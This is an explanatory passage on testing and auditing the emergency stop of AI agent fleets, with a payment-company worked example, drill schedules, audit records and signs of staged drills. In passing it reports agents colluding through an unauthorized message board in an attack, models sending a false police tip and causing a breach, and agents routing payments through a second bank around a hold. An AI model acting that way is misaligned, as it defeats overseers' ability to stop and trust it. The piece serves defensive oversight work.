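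The two tests correspond roughly to delivery and settling. Plants may also measure the response in several steps, provided that the steps cover the whole path, and it is safer if the steps overlap. If one test ended on the near side of a connector and the next began on the far side, neither would test the connector. Similarly, if the payment company's probes end at the payment server's network port and its payment tests begin inside the payment software, neither covers the path between the two.

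Plants combine these rare timings with much more frequent checks. About every 12 hours, operators compare the readings of redundant channels to spot one that has drifted. Technicians can time some temperature sensors in place by passing a current through them and recording how quickly they heat up. The plant has to verify a response time again after maintenance that might affect it. Intervals of several years suit hardware that ages slowly and changes only after a formal review, but they would be far too long for agents whose software changes every week.

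Machine makers and factories time how long a press takes to stop. A technician fixes a position sensor to the ram, triggers the stop during the dangerous part of the stroke, and records how long the ram keeps moving. Many factories repeat this test once a year and after work on the brake. For certain presses whose operators reach in by hand, US workplace rules also require a brake monitor, which checks the braking on every stroke and blocks the next stroke if the press stops too slowly for the distance between the safeguard and the danger area.

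The brake monitor tests the brake during ordinary work and acts on the result automatically. The payment company could do the same by timing every nightly pause and blocking the morning restart if the system took longer than 15 seconds to pause. Unlike a press's brake, a software stop can fail without first becoming slower, so a good result one night is weaker evidence that the stop will work the next morning.

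### What the guidance for AI agents adds

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls the team test mentioned earlier a stand-down drill and says it should be run before agents get access to any system. The article's main reason is the break-in at Hugging Face. Before the attack, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 then took part in the attack. Testers would have learned little about how to stop them by testing one agent at a time.

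AWS's guidance is more specific about schedules than the stand-down drill. Besides the monthly fault tests, it recommends quarterly "game days", on which the operations team deliberately causes failures and practises its response. However, the guidance is about keeping agents working when something fails, so agents that pass its tests can still work around a stop. Suppose engineers have taught the payment agents to use a second bank whenever the first refuses a payment, and have tested this fallback every month. When the payment server imposes a hold, the agents may treat it as a failure and send the money through the second bank. Every test of a fallback should therefore include a stop order that must override the fallback.

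Monthly testing, the minimum, is also too infrequent for the fleet's stop. If a silent fault occurred once a year, the stop would be broken 4 percent of the time. It would meet the 0.1 percent target only if such faults occurred no more than about once in 42 years.

On 16 October 2026, NIST (the US federal standards agency), NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency) and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guide contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little supervision. It calls such systems "super intelligence" and says that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. Its examples of an incident include unauthorized financial transactions.

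Organisations should build ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate agents, test them with people and AI systems before deployment, and run drills. They should use AI systems as attackers only where an agent that exceeds its task could not harm critical systems. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. The payment company can test its policy by switching off its own monitor and checking that the fleet goes on hold.

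National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that organisations check that the shutdown mechanisms work before they restart any agents after an incident, and confirm that the improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. A shutdown drill before a restart is more useful than most drills, because whatever caused the incident may also have damaged the shutdown mechanism.

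The practices on technical controls and drills give no time limit or test interval, and National Law Review's summary of all ten practices mentions neither. "Rapidly" is therefore as vague as "immediately" in the laws discussed earlier. The lawyer who wrote the summary still expects the practices to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. If so, a company's drill records could be used in court, and a company that ran no drills would have little evidence to offer.

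### The records an auditor needs

An audit checks whether the company's claim about its stop is true. The auditor needs the raw records for this, so the company should keep:

- the console's log of every stop order, opened when the operator presses the button
- the bank's payment records, which the bank sends straight to the auditor
- the comparisons between the console's clock and the bank's
- the load on each server during each stop
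- the history of every setting on the control path
- a numbered list of all drills, including those that failed, were void or never took place

The agents must be unable to alter these records, and the records also need to last. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days, and a breach by a Google model that Google took about four months to confirm. He sells incident response, but the argument for keeping records longer does not depend on that. A company with yearly audits should keep the records for well over a year.

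The auditor then recomputes the timings. Suppose the company reports that a drill took 3.5 seconds, and the raw records show the following:

| Event | Time | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Operator presses the stop button | 14:02:10.0 | Console |
| Operator confirms the order | 14:02:12.0 | Console |
| Console shows "held" | 14:02:15.5 | Console |
| Last payment clears | 14:02:21.6 | Bank, up to 2.3 seconds behind |

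The company measured from the confirmation to the message on the screen. Its own requirement is to measure from the button press to the last cleared payment, which cleared by 14:02:23.9 on the console's clock. The stop therefore took up to 13.9 seconds, which is within the 15-second limit but about four times the reported figure and more than twice the 6 seconds the design allows. The bank took about 8 seconds to process the last payment instead of 2, so the company's worst-case sum is wrong.

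### A drill the auditor controls

Recomputing the company's figures can't reveal what it never recorded, so the auditor also needs to trigger a drill. One way is to agree on a one-month period, pick a random time within it and tell only a director and the bank. The auditor also chooses the conditions, for instance by disconnecting one server first.

The auditor can test the drill's coverage by starting a program that uses the fleet's bank credentials to send one cent every few seconds to an account the auditor controls. The requirement covers every program with those credentials, so these payments must end too. If they continue, the company has stopped its agents but not everything that can spend its money. The operators must not know about the program, or they may stop it separately.

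A company may also prepare a test so carefully that it no longer resembles an emergency. The following signs would make an auditor look closer.

| Sign | Where it shows | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer than 20 payments a second just before the stop | Bank's records | Few invoices that day |
| A cache lifetime shortened before the drill and restored afterwards | History of settings | Planned maintenance |
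| An operator who reacts within a second or two in every "unannounced" drill | Console log, staff messages | The operator was watching the screen |
| Missing numbers in the list of drills | Drill list | Staff cancelled a drill for a good reason |

Auditors can also check the spread of the timings. The workers still fetch their orders every 15 seconds, so stops of a single agent at random moments should be spread evenly over about 15 seconds. If the company shows ten such stops and every worker fetched the order within 5 seconds, the probability of that happening by chance is about one in 59,000. More probably, someone timed the orders to suit the workers or left out the slower results.

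A Eurasia Review article distinguishes between evidence that an intervention failed to contain a system in time and evidence that is missing or unreliable. In the second case, control is unverified, and the article argues the organisation should reduce the system's permissions. Auditors can use the same three verdicts of pass, fail and unverified. Otherwise, a company with poor records might get a better audit result than one whose complete log shows a late stop.

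Lawyers may make that evidence harder to get. National Law Review advises companies to consider having their lawyers direct incident investigations so that the findings can stay confidential in court. An audit contract should guarantee access to the raw timings, even if the company keeps its own analysis of them confidential.

### No published audit so far

No AI developer appears to have published an independent audit of its stop function. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for Control Room remains the most specific public claim, and CIOL notes that the company has not disclosed how many false alerts led to interventions. Real incidents provide only rough timings. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July, and ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour.

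The methods above would work for Control Room. An auditor could pick running jobs at random, order them to stop at the busiest time of day, and read the time of each job's last output in the inference engines' own logs. The auditor would also record how long the jobs' scripts kept acting, which the 35-second figure excludes. OpenAI also claims that model output stops if Control Room goes down. Raj reports that the system then refuses every request for output. An auditor could check this by cutting a group of test jobs off from Control Room and timing how long they continue.
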